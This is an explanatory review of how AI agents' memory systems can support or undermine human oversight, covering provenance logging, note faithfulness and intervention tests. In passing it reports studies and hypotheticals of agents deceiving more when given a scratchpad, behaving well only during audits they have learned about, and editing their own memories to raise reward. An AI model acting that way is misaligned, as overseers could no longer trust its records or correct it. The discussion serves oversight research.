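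Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, writes notes for itself by default. The agent saves only what seems useful for later sessions, such as build commands, lessons from debugging and the user's preferences. Each project has its own folder of notes. Users can also write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and the software loads both kinds of memory at the start of every session.

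An overseer can open all of these files, but what she reads may differ from what the model received. The software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes, so a note further down may have played no part in a session. It also removes some comments from the instruction files before passing them to the model. It loads instruction files in a subfolder only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. To find out what the model received on a given day, the overseer needs a log of the loaded text as well as the files.

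Anthropic also states that Claude treats both kinds of memory as "context, not enforced configuration". If two instructions contradict each other, the model may follow either one, and it follows long files less reliably than short ones. An overseer who finds the instruction "Never push directly to main" (never change the shared version of the code directly) cannot conclude that the agent never does so. To rule out an action, a company has to block it in the software's settings, which apply whatever the model decides.

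Users themselves may not know what their assistants have stored. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that the systems had created 96% of them without the user's authorization.

### DeChant's case for memory as oversight

DeChant (2025) makes the strongest argument that memory can make agents safer, in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*. Episodic memory is memory of particular events one took part in, such as a trip to Paris, as opposed to general facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. An agent's episodic memory is more like a transcript than a note.

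DeChant starts from the problem of monitoring agents that will work on long tasks, such as running a power grid or giving medical consultations. Nobody can watch every step, so people will have to rely on the agents to remember and report what they did. A good memory could be more useful than an ordinary log because an overseer could ask in plain language whether the agent had ever done a certain thing, or what was different this time.

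He also argues that explaining why an agent did something requires an accurate history of what it did. This claim is modest and seems right. He would like memories to go further and record how the agent's internal states, such as its goals, combined with what it perceived to produce an action. A transcript does not contain this, except where the model wrote about its own reasons, and that account may be wrong.

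Memory could also give people control over agents. If agents plan by reusing past episodes, people can change the plans by changing the episodes. They could add a good example to imitate, add a bad one as a warning, or delete an episode they don't want repeated. They could give a fleet of agents the same memories to make its behaviour more uniform. A government could inspect a system's memories to check that nobody had used it for military purposes in breach of an agreement.

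DeChant thinks an agent's own history is unusually easy to control. Developers cannot yet reliably remove information from a model's weights, and an agent with internet access can look up much of what they do remove. The agent's history is not on the internet, so whoever controls the memory store can withhold that history from the agent.

This argument works best when the store is the only trace of what the agent did, but agents that act in the world leave other traces. If the company deletes the note about the test database, the agent may still find a comment it left in the code, or an email telling a colleague about the fix. Deleting a memory also gives control only if the memory affects what the agent does, and an agent that would start the database without the note will behave as before.

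### His risks and his four principles

DeChant also names four dangers he expects memory to bring, starting with deception. Unlike a single lie, a long deception requires remembering what one did and what one told other people. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a crude form of memory, so the experiment is only weak evidence about agents that remember for months.

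An agent's memory may also hold information that people would rather the agent forgot. One member of a household could use a robot's memories to spy on the others, and companies or governments could demand access to those memories.

Another danger is that memories have unpredictable effects. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner go to the neighbour's apartment to borrow sugar. Later, when someone asks the robot to bake cookies, it enters the neighbour's apartment by itself, because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission. An overseer could have read the robot's memory of the visit beforehand and found nothing false in it.

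An agent that remembers its past has more information about its own situation. It might learn when safety audits happen and what they cover, and then behave well only during audits.

In response, DeChant proposes four principles:

- People should be able to interpret an agent's memories, either directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
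- Memories should be in a format that people can separate from the rest of the system.
- Agents should not be able to edit their memories.

A folder of text files does well on the first three. The fourth conflicts with current designs, since Claude Code's notes exist only because the agent writes them. A-MEM, one of the research systems in Wang and colleagues' survey, also relinks its notes as new ones arrive. DeChant accepts that something has to shape a memory when the system creates it, but he doesn't want the agent to change it afterwards. He worries that if an agent's reward depends on a report drawn from its memory, the agent could get more reward by changing the memory than by doing better work.

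The principle makes more sense for transcripts than for notes. The software can record a transcript without the model's help and lock it, while the agent writes and revises its notes in a separate place. If every note points to the transcript behind it, an overseer who doubts the note can check it. The main drawback is storage. DeChant himself expects raw records, especially video, to be too bulky to keep and search, and expects agents to rely on compressed versions. The overseer may then have only the agent's summary, with nothing to check it against.

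### What an audit needs on record

A memory's provenance is the record of where it came from, when the system wrote it and how it changed. Wang and colleagues list which details a system should attach to each memory when writing it and which it should log when retrieving it. The table shows the main ones for the note about the test database, with invented entries.

| What to record | Entry for the note | What an overseer can check with it |
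|---|---|---|
| Source | Transcript of 3 March, failed test run | Whether the episode supports the note |
| Author and time | The agent, 3 March, 14:20 | Whether a person or a model wrote it, and whether it is out of date |
| How the system produced it | Summary of one episode | How much interpretation went into it |
| Changes | 20 March: the agent changed "tests" to "all tests" | When the advice became broader, and who broadened it |
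| Retrieval context | Loaded on 2 April for the checkout task | Which tasks received the note |
| Later use | The agent's first command on 2 April | What to look at again if the note turns out to be wrong |

If the system doesn't save a note's source and time along with the note, an auditor has only the wording to go on. A note that looks sensible can still come from a misunderstanding, a joke or an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page.

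These entries are not equally reliable. The software can log as fact that it loaded the note on 2 April. If the agent adds that it started the database because of the note, that is a self-report, which Wang and colleagues consider the weakest kind of link. A log can't show whether the agent would have acted differently without the note. Finding that out takes something like the deletion test for cited cases.

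Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. A false memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it, so an auditor needs to know both whether the memory affected the agent and whether the transcript confirms the memory.

Whoever runs an agent might be able to alter its log or delete parts of it, since none of the system descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed showed that the log was protected from later editing. This matters little when developers are debugging their own agent, but an outside auditor would have to trust the operator that the log is complete.

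### What two surveys found

Both surveys appeared in June 2026 and reached similar conclusions through different approaches. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and concluded that memory provenance "remains underdeveloped" because designers of memory systems mainly aim for good recall, personalization, efficiency and coherence.

They rated seven memory systems, including MemGPT, Mem0 and A-MEM, on how well each supports an audit. All seven had at least partial support for tracing what they wrote and retrieved. None had full support for handling conflicts between memories or for checking a memory against its evidence. The only systems with full support for either were security tools that monitor the agent from outside and track how information flows during a run. Those tools can show how the agent uses a memory in the current session, but they don't record the memory's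 history or keep their findings after the session ends.

Ding and colleagues covered far more works (435) and recorded which stages in the life of a memory each one dealt with. One work could count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works | Share of the 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving records | 269 | 62% |
| Writing records | 200 | 46% |
| Updating records | 127 | 29% |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 | 20% |
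| Forgetting records | 66 | 15% |
| Undoing the effects of a bad record | 27 | 6% |

They describe the work on audit as sparse and shallow. They say this is because an audit depends on what the system recorded earlier. If the system did not save where a memory came from, or which memories influenced each action, an auditor can inspect the memory's current content but not its part in a past decision. They add that many memory systems are adapted from search databases, which have no place to store the reasons for each action. Their most concrete example of an audit is a 2023 system that displays an agent's memories as objects on a screen, so that a user can edit one and watch the agent's behaviour change.

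The explanation is more convincing than the exact counts. A fifth of the works is not a tiny share, and a count of topics is weak evidence of quality. Ding and colleagues call their collection a scoped map, not a census. Wang and colleagues started with 15 works and followed citations, and they rated the systems themselves without an independent second rater. The surveys also overlap in several of the memory systems they discuss. Companies may keep better internal logs than they describe in public, but an outside overseer can rely only on what they disclose. Ding and colleagues found that the public controls of products like ChatGPT and Claude Code usually let people edit or switch off memory, but rarely show how one memory was derived from another.

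### Keeping records and deleting them

A full record of what an agent does helps an overseer, but it also threatens the privacy of anyone who talks to the agent, as DeChant acknowledges. Wang and colleagues note that such records can contain passwords, confidential documents and private data, so a company that collects them for safety creates a new security risk.

Deletion is also harder than it looks. If a customer asks the online shop to erase her home address, it may be in the agent's notes, in the transcript of her chat, in a summary of the week's orders and in the embeddings the software made from all three. Ding and colleagues report research in which supposedly forgotten information came back when someone asked for it indirectly.

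Provenance records help because they show which summary came from which transcript, so a system can find the copies. Ding and colleagues describe a method that, when someone deletes a source, withdraws everything derived from it and restores only what passes a new check. The method needs a complete record of what came from what. Systems that summarize without keeping their sources lack that record, so they are bad at both audit and deletion.

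Protecting privacy does conflict with stopping operators from tampering with the record. One proposed ledger accepts new entries but blocks every change to old ones. An auditor could trust it, but the shop could not remove the customer's address from it. Wang and colleagues suggest securing only the structure of the record, meaning which entries exist, their order and how they connect. An auditor could then detect a missing entry without seeing anyone's private data, but she would not know what the entry contained, and it might have explained the agent's action.

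DeChant's principle that users should have complete control over an agent's memories has a similar difficulty. It suits someone who owns a household robot and doesn't want it to remember a family argument, but in an inspection for military use, the user may be the party under inspection and could delete the evidence first. The rules on deletion therefore have to depend on who is asking and what the record is for. For instance, the shop could erase the customer's address from every copy and still keep an entry showing that the agent changed her order at 14:20 at her request.

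## Do an agent's notes match the experience behind them?

An overseer who doubts a note can compare it with the transcript it came from, if the system kept one. The comparison is difficult because a note can be wrong even when every fact in it is true.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a note that reads "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". Suppose a user mentioned in March that she had moved to Boston, and in May that she liked her new job. Both facts are in the history, but she may have moved to live near her sister and found the job afterwards. The history supports the note only if it also shows that the job was the reason for the move.

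Liu and Zhao call these requirements the note's obligations. Write $\mathcal{O}(m)$ for the obligations of a note $m$, and $\ell(o,E)$ for the label that an assessor gives to obligation $o$ after reading the evidence $E$. The label can be supported, contradicted, insufficient evidence or ambiguous. Then

$$Y(m,E)=\mathbf{1}\big[\,\ell(o,E)=\text{supported for every } o\in\mathcal{O}(m)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. In plain words, the evidence supports a note only if it supports everything the note asserts, including the links between facts. The Boston note scores 0 on the two messages, while "The user moved to Boston and has a new job" scores 1.

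Memory systems do write notes that misstate the experience behind them. In one note that Liu and Zhao examined, a man named Tim has been learning the violin for about four months. He was learning the violin, but the four months came from an answer about playing the piano. Another user was learning to draw and, separately, found his new phone frustrating, but in the note he is frustrated with his drawing. In a third note, a woman who hoped to set up a sports academy is already building one.

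### Citations and the wider history

Liu and Zhao audited 400 unedited notes, 200 from each of two public collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. A language model had written each note and cited passages as its source. Assessors judged every note twice, once against the cited passages alone and once against a wider selection from the earlier conversation. For the wider selection, a BM25 search added at most 12 passages that shared words with the note, with a limit of 16 passages in all. The search excluded anything said after the model wrote the note, as well as earlier notes, since a note drawn from the same conversation is not independent evidence.

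The assessors were also language models. Two of them labelled each note without access to the writer's citations, and another resolved differences between their labels. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 96% of a sample.

| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 200 | 200 |
| Supported by the cited passages | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Cited passages insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those insufficient cases that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
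| Supported after the wider search | 79.5% | 77.0% |

After the wider search, 17% to 21% of the notes still lacked support. A few others stayed undecided because the search reached its limit. Some of the unsupported notes may be valid, since a search for shared words can miss a passage that makes the same point in different words.

An auditor who reads only the citations can therefore make two opposite errors.

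| | The history supports the note | The history does not support the note |
|---|---|---|
| **The citations look sufficient** | She rightly accepts it | She wrongly accepts it |
| **The citations look insufficient** | She wrongly rejects it | She rightly rejects it |

The percentages work out to 187 notes with insufficient citations, and the wider history supported 112 of them, so an auditor who rejected all 187 would have been wrong three times in five. Wrong acceptances were rarer. By the same percentages, at most 12 of the 201 notes with sufficient citations lost their support in the wider search. The violin note is an example. Its cited passages seemed to support it, and the assessors found the error only when they saw more of the conversation.

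### Evidence scattered over several episodes

Of those 201 notes, 39 could be established only by combining several passages. A checker that requires a single passage to establish the whole note would reject all 39, so a checker has to be able to combine passages. But this also makes it easier to accept a combination that the history never established.

Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of matched examples that varied whether the evidence for a note was close together or spread out, and whether it supported the note. With spread-out evidence, the checking model, Qwen, caught only 8.6% of the invalid notes when it judged each note as a whole, and 11.4% when it also had a list of the obligations. They call this the distributed-evidence paradox.

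Qwen seems to accept invalid notes because the passages make them plausible, not because the passages are far apart. When the researchers replaced the plausible but inadequate passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, in the same positions, its acceptance of invalid notes fell from 65–88%, depending on the method, to 0–10%. In the Boston example, a checker that has read about a move and a job readily accepts that one caused the other, but it rejects the note if it has read about neither.

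Checking each fact separately makes the problem worse. "She moved because of the job" and "she moved and has a job" break down into the same two facts, so the causal link is never checked. On 512 constructed records, Qwen caught 16.5% of unsupported links this way, compared with 60.8% when it judged the whole note. With Qwen, listing the facts together with the links between them worked about as well as judging the whole note. With another model, Gemma, the same method rejected every valid note that depended on several passages.

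### Deciding which notes to keep

A system could use a checking model to decide whether to store each new note. Liu and Zhao tested this on the 391 notes with a settled label, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not.

| Model | What the model checked | Unsupported notes admitted | Supported notes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
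| Qwen | Wider history, with a list of obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma | Wider history, with a list of obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama | Wider history, with a list of obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% |

The gates admitted 59% to almost 90% of the unsupported notes. Given only the citations, Qwen admitted unsupported notes nearly as often as valid ones, so an overseer could learn very little from its approval. Access to the wider history helped the gates accept valid notes with incomplete citations. Gemma admitted 58.0% of these with only the citations and 95.5% with the wider history. But the wider history also led Gemma and Llama to admit more unsupported notes. Qwen admitted fewer, 76.9% instead of 84.6%, but the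 test included only 78 unsupported notes, so the difference is six notes and could easily be chance.

Making the checker examine more details, an obvious response, can lead it to reject valid notes. Liu and Zhao took notes they knew to be valid and added two or four further true statements to the checklist, without changing the notes. With four extra statements, Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen still admitted 98.1%, though its confidence fell for almost every note.

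We should expect some valid notes to fail when every statement has to pass. If a checker wrongly rejects one true statement in twenty, and its errors are independent, a valid note with ten statements passes with probability $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. The models in this test gave one verdict on the whole list, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide. Some rejections may also have been correct by a strict standard. The extra statements came from other notes about the same conversation, but the checker's evidence stayed the same and may not have included the passages that support them.

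### Mistakes that become lessons

The HaluMem notes come from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding where memory systems go wrong. The benchmark distinguishes fabricated, erroneous, conflicting and missing memories. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made him reconsider his dislike of them, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots".

Agents also write notes about their own work, and these can turn a mistake into advice. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent whose rules forbid paying for booking changes with travel certificates. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and try again. In the study, three people compared stored lessons with the evidence from retail customer-service tasks. When an agent drew lessons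 from its own single attempt, 22% of the lessons endorsed a mistake it had made. This is not a general error rate, because the sample covered only tasks with at least one failed attempt. The paper also does not give the number of lessons.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the rate to 5% by having two different models attempt each task, a third draft the lessons, and the first two approve them. Requiring both approvals blocked 88% of wrong lessons but kept only 82% of correct ones, while a single reviewer blocked 60% to 68% and kept 88% to 90%. In selected cases where an agent had retrieved a wrong lesson, it repeated the mistake in 50% of runs. Deleting the lesson reduced this to 30% and correcting it reduced it to 20%, which suggests that overseers should correct bad notes when they can, rather than delete them.

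An agent's account of its failure can even concern a different task. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied logs of an agent that wrote a note after each failed attempt at a simulated household chore. In 16 chores where it kept writing nearly the same note, none of its 121 notes named the right object. When the chore was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. An overseer could catch this by comparing the note with the task description. The logs come from an old model, GPT-3.5, and the newer GPT-4o mini always named the right object. The logs list these chores as eventually solved, which is odd if the agent was following notes about something else, so mismatched records may explain part of the result.

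The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a remedy that requires the agent to cite specific episodes for every lesson. To store the lesson that a service is unreliable, for example, the agent would have to cite three occasions when the service failed. This should discourage baseless lessons, but the violin note also had citations that looked sufficient.

### What a summary leaves out

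A note can also fail by leaving something out. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tested Mem0 and MemU, two systems that rewrite each session into short entries. As sessions grew longer, the systems lost more of the evidence needed to answer later questions.

Leaving the evidence out of a note also makes an error harder to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The model accepts a false claim that the pens cost $27, so it calculates a total of $55. If the note keeps only that total, a later message that the pens were miscounted does not help, because the prices and quantities are gone. The model can work out the correct total of $46 if the note keeps the list of items instead.

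Kwon compared the two kinds of note at equal length. Without the source, none of the eight models tested could reliably recover the right answer. Four confidently repeated the old value, though they would have declined to answer if the memory had been empty. Keeping the source helped most when it was short and easy to identify, like a shopping list. Months of conversation are harder to preserve this way.

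### Errors from rewriting

Many systems keep revising their notes, which gives errors more chances to enter. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated rounds of rewriting. When Gemma first extracted the notes, its error rate was 8.4% for when something happened and 15.8% for whether it was planned, uncertain or done. By the fourth round, the rates were 69.7% and 78.1%. Qwen's rose above 90%. The set of notes also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole rise. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates a similar problem, in which repeated summaries turn a user's mild preference into a strong one until the agent acts against what the user wanted.

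Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tried to separate the effect of rewriting notes from the effect of bad experience. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. It still solved all 19 when it wrote its notes in one pass, but when it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. In another experiment, on a longer stream of puzzles, they varied what the model could do to its notes.

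| How the system updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw episodes and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

These scores measure how useful the notes were, so they are only indirect evidence of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to the model merging episodes that did not belong together, dropping the conditions under which a lesson held, and fitting its lessons too closely to a few examples. The same episodes also produced different notes depending on their order and grouping, so an overseer cannot reconstruct what happened from a note. This is a good reason to mark which memories are observations, inferences or revisions, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Even careful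 notes may be misapplied, as *The Memory Trap* (2026) found when agents used notes from harmless sessions too widely.

A raw transcript is a better check on a note than another note is, but it is not always independent of the note. A faulty rule can lead an agent to act wrongly, and the agent may later draw the same rule from the transcript of that run. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction and point out that deleting the original rule leaves the transcript in place. An auditor who traces the new rule to its source would find an episode that seems to confirm it. To see that the confirmation was circular, she would need a record of which notes the agent had loaded during that episode.

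So far, the only evidence that this happens is an association between earlier faulty rules and later ones. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also compared agents that stored their distilled guidance with agents that discarded it after each task and kept only the transcripts. Discarding worked better in all four settings. On household tasks with one model, agents that discarded the guidance succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for agents that stored it. With another model, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. These results fit their account, but stored guidance could also do harm because agents reuse it where it doesn't apply.

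A note may also match its source exactly and still mislead, because an outsider planted the record or the facts changed after the agent wrote it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) studies the second case, in which every stored record is accurate but the reasons for an earlier verdict no longer hold. For example, an agent might have approved a web page for publication before someone edited a figure that the page relies on. When the agent recorded what each verdict rested on and looked this up before acting, it was nearly as safe as an agent that rechecked everything, and it made 37% fewer checks in the main setting. The method works only to the extent that the agent writes those reasons down.

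## Do agents act on the memories they retrieve?

A note can match its transcript in every detail and still have no effect on what the agent does. For example, the online shop's agent might have started the test database even without its note.

A model can also have the right memory in its input and fail to apply it. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, includes the stored fact that Marek gives his carved wooden coin only to people he has been friends with for at least seven years. In one test where the friendship was long enough, the model quoted the memory but still hedged.

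### Changing the memory and comparing

Researchers can test a memory's influence by intervention. They change the memory, hold everything else fixed and compare what the agent does. Write the agent's output as

$$y=\pi(x,R,N)$$

where $x$ is the task, $R$ the retrieved transcripts, $N$ the retrieved notes and $\pi$ the model with its fixed weights. If the output changes when an altered version $N'$ takes the place of $N$, the notes made a difference. This is the deletion test for cited cases, applied to text in a model's input. Zhao and colleagues use the term "experience faithfulness" for this kind of dependence, and they measure it mainly by comparing success rates over many tasks.

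It is hard to isolate the effect of editing a stored note, because the edit may also change which notes the next search returns. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) reports an example with arithmetic problems. When the software searched again after the edits, repairing stored entries seemed to lower accuracy by 3 percentage points. With the retrieved entries held fixed, repairs raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

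Zhao and colleagues alter the text of a memory after the system retrieves it, which avoids most of this problem. In systems that learn as they go, an altered memory can still change how the agent does one task, and therefore what it stores for the next one.

### Four memory systems

The study, which appeared in January 2026 and then at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers four systems. ExpeL gathers transcripts and notes in a training phase and then stops learning. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps updating a store of past solutions and tips while it works. ReasoningBank gives the agent only notes. G-Memory serves teams of agents and supplies both kinds of memory. The nine test environments include simulated household chores, shopping and other websites, mathematics and question answering. The abstract gives the number of language models as 13, while the description of the setup gives it as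 10 but lists 13.

| Intervention | On transcripts | On notes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Deletes the steps, keeps the introductory line | Deletes the advice, keeps the introductory line |
| Shuffle | Puts the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Damages key parts of the advice |
| Irrelevant | Substitutes transcripts of unrelated tasks | Substitutes generic statements, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
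| Filler | Not used | Replaces all the text with symbols |

The researchers also ran the systems with a whole section of memory removed, including its introductory line.

The "Corrupt" intervention is a weak test. In the paper's example, a note advises the agent to look up the exact name or title when search results conflict. The corrupted version replaces "or" and "title" with error markers but leaves the rest of the advice readable. An agent could follow it just as well as before, so an unchanged score shows little about whether the agent uses the note. "Irrelevant" and "Filler" are much better tests because they leave no usable advice.

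Altering transcripts usually changed performance, but altering notes often did not. The table gives results for G-Memory on 134 household chores, using Qwen3-235B.

| What the researchers changed | Chores completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% |
| Replaced curated transcripts with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Emptied the transcripts the agents had collected themselves | 71.6% |
| Replaced the notes with symbols | 77.6% |

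The agents completed one fewer chore out of 134 when symbols replaced their notes, and 41 fewer when they were given irrelevant transcripts. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own transcripts was enough to lower success from 75.4% to 47.0%. The agents may have relied on the order of events, or the scrambled examples may have misled them, but the transcripts influenced them either way.

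The pattern held in ExpeL for Qwen3 models of six sizes, although the larger ones write better notes for themselves. It also held for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 53 on HotpotQA with its notes intact and between 47 and 56 with altered notes. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles.

### A text that helps whatever it contains

Notes might have little effect only because the agent also has transcripts, so Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, whose agents receive no transcripts. They used WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. Removing the notes lowered the success rate in all four groups of tasks. Corrupting the notes, or replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols, barely lowered it or slightly raised it. Results were similar with three other models.

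A text can therefore help an agent without the agent using its content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit from the mere presence of a block of text, or from its format. An overseer who compared only runs with and without notes would conclude that the advice was working. If she then read the notes, she would probably find some sensible advice that seemed to explain the improvement.

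This reading assumes that the notes help, and a later rerun casts some doubt on that. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran ReasoningBank on WebArena three times per setting. The table compares it with a plain agent that had no memory. Both used Gemini 3 Flash and were limited to ten steps.

| Tasks | ReasoningBank | Plain agent |
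|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| Reddit | 39.9% | 45.3% |
| Shop administration | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| GitLab (software projects) | 23.0% | 27.2% |

The notes brought no clear gain anywhere. But the two agents used different prompts and code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the notes. Zhao and colleagues used a different model and allowed 30 steps.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested the effect of mere presence more directly, on coding tasks, by replacing the agent's memory with a short passage about a mother who cooks dumplings and a cat asleep on a sofa. Over 444 runs for each of three models, success was 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points lower than with no memory, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The irrelevant text did not help these agents, so the effect in ReasoningBank may be specific to its prompts or to website tasks.

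### When neither kind of memory matters

Zhao and colleagues found the least sensitivity in question answering. They gave ExpeL, running on Qwen3-32B, 100 questions from each of two collections. Answering a question takes several steps, such as finding out who a Grand Duke's wife was and then why she died. The table shows how many answers exactly matched the reference.

| Condition | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
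|---|---|---|
| Memory unchanged | 62 | 48 |
| Transcripts emptied | 65 | 43 |
| Transcripts shuffled | 63 | 46 |
| Transcripts irrelevant | 63 | 47 |
| Notes emptied | 63 | 47 |
| Notes corrupted | 64 | 44 |
| Notes irrelevant | 65 | 45 |
| Notes replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 |

For a score near 50 on 100 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}=0.05$, or five points, and no change in the table is larger than that. Every alteration raised the score on the first collection and lowered it on the second. But all seven comparisons in a column share one baseline, so a baseline that was slightly low by chance in the first column and slightly high in the second could produce this pattern. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, the directions reversed. No alteration beat the baseline of 60 on the first collection, and six of the seven beat the baseline of 37 on the second.

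Zhao and colleagues conclude that memory had little to add because the model could rely on what it had learned in training. This may be right, but more than half of the MuSiQue answers were wrong, so there were many that a useful memory could have corrected. The table shows that neither kind of memory had a detectable effect on the score, but not why.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents generally neglect notes because of the notes themselves, the way models process their input, and tasks like these questions, for which models already know enough from training.

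An analysis of the quality of ReasoningBank's notes covered WebArena tasks that an agent solved without the notes but failed with them. In most of these failures, the agent was distracted from the user's goal, relied on assumptions that did not fit the current page, or jumped to a conclusion without checking. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of the failures, depending on the website. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the causes were more mixed, and half of the failures in map tasks were premature conclusions.

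In one example, a user asks for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with notes types the search and sees a list of unrelated products. It then follows a note on what to do when results are missing and tells the user that there are no Anker chargers. Without notes, the agent presses Enter after typing the search and finds several, priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

This is evidence that the agent used the note, but badly. Zhao and colleagues describe agents as disregarding or misinterpreting their notes. The difference matters to an overseer trying to explain an action, because a note the agent misinterpreted may have caused that action, while one it disregarded is harmless.

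Another of the paper's examples seems to be misjudged. The user asks what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The paper counts the answer given without notes, $365.42, as a success. But that sum belongs to order 170, which a different example in the same paper dates to May 2023, so it cannot have been cancelled in 2022. The agent with notes was marked as failing, though it at least chose an order from October 2022. The error categories are reliable only if the verdicts are, and Hajimiri and colleagues found similar trouble with verdicts from language models. In their shopping runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 53% of the tasks that ReasoningBank's judge had marked as successes were failures. Many of the original notes may therefore have been poor, which would also help explain why scrambling them did so little harm.

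The evidence about processing comes from gradients, which measure how strongly a model's output would respond to a tiny change in each part of its input. Zhao and colleagues divided the prompt into the instructions, the notes, the transcripts and the record of the current task. Their approximate score for a section $s$ amounts to

$$G_s=\frac{1}{|W_s|}\sum_{i\in W_s}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert$$

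where $W_s$ is the set of words or word fragments in the section, $e_i$ is the embedding of each one, and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives its output a low probability. A low score means that small changes to that section would hardly affect the output. In Qwen3 models doing household chores, notes had low scores throughout the network's layers, transcripts had moderate ones, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers.

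These scores fit the other results, but the researchers computed them only for the prompt just before the agent's final action. If a note had led the agent to the right drawer at its second step, that step would already be in the record of the current task, and the note's influence would show up in the record's score. Emptying the notes also raised the score of the leftover section in the early layers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the section contains anything useful.

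### Level scores can hide changed actions

The method's main weakness is that it measures the success rate, which hides changes that cancel out. Suppose altering a memory rescues $r$ tasks out of $n$ and breaks $b$. The success rate changes by $(r-b)/n$, but the outcome changes on a share $(r+b)/n$ of the tasks. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) counted both kinds of change when it compared agents with and without memory on 120 tasks in each of five domains. In formal verification, where software checks a proof, the paper's own memory method rescued 17 tasks and broke 11. The net gain was 5% of the tasks, but the outcome differed on 23%. For ReasoningBank, the net change was never more than five tasks in any domain, but many individual outcomes could have changed, or almost none.

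Some of those changes would have happened anyway. When Hajimiri and colleagues ran ReasoningBank three times on the same shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, 53.5% of the tasks succeeded at least once and 38.5% every time. About 15% therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others without any deliberate change.

An intervention needs a control for this reason. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of models that control robots, replacing a remembered fact with a different one changed 14.2% of outcomes, while a control that altered the stored numbers by the smallest possible amount changed 11.9%. Without the control, the 14.2% would look like good evidence that the robots used the fact.

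An agent can also act differently and finish with the same result. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of six agents answering HotpotQA questions. Each agent had one passage, and only two of the six contained evidence. The agents could read one another's answers before revising their own. Some teams started with saved statistics about which colleagues had been useful, and others with none.

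The saved statistics raised the share of choices in which an agent consulted a colleague who held evidence by 4.9 percentage points with one model and 4.1 with another, and both increases were statistically significant. Final-answer scores changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero, so someone who looked only at the answers could not have told that memory was influencing the agents' choices. This memory consists of numbers that a formula uses to pick a colleague, so it affects actions more directly than a written note does, but notes could also change an agent's actions without changing its scores.

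To look for such effects, researchers can stop an agent at a fixed point and compare the probabilities of its next action with and without a memory. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, one measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a P_a\log_2\frac{P_a}{M_a}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q_a\log_2\frac{Q_a}{M_a}$$

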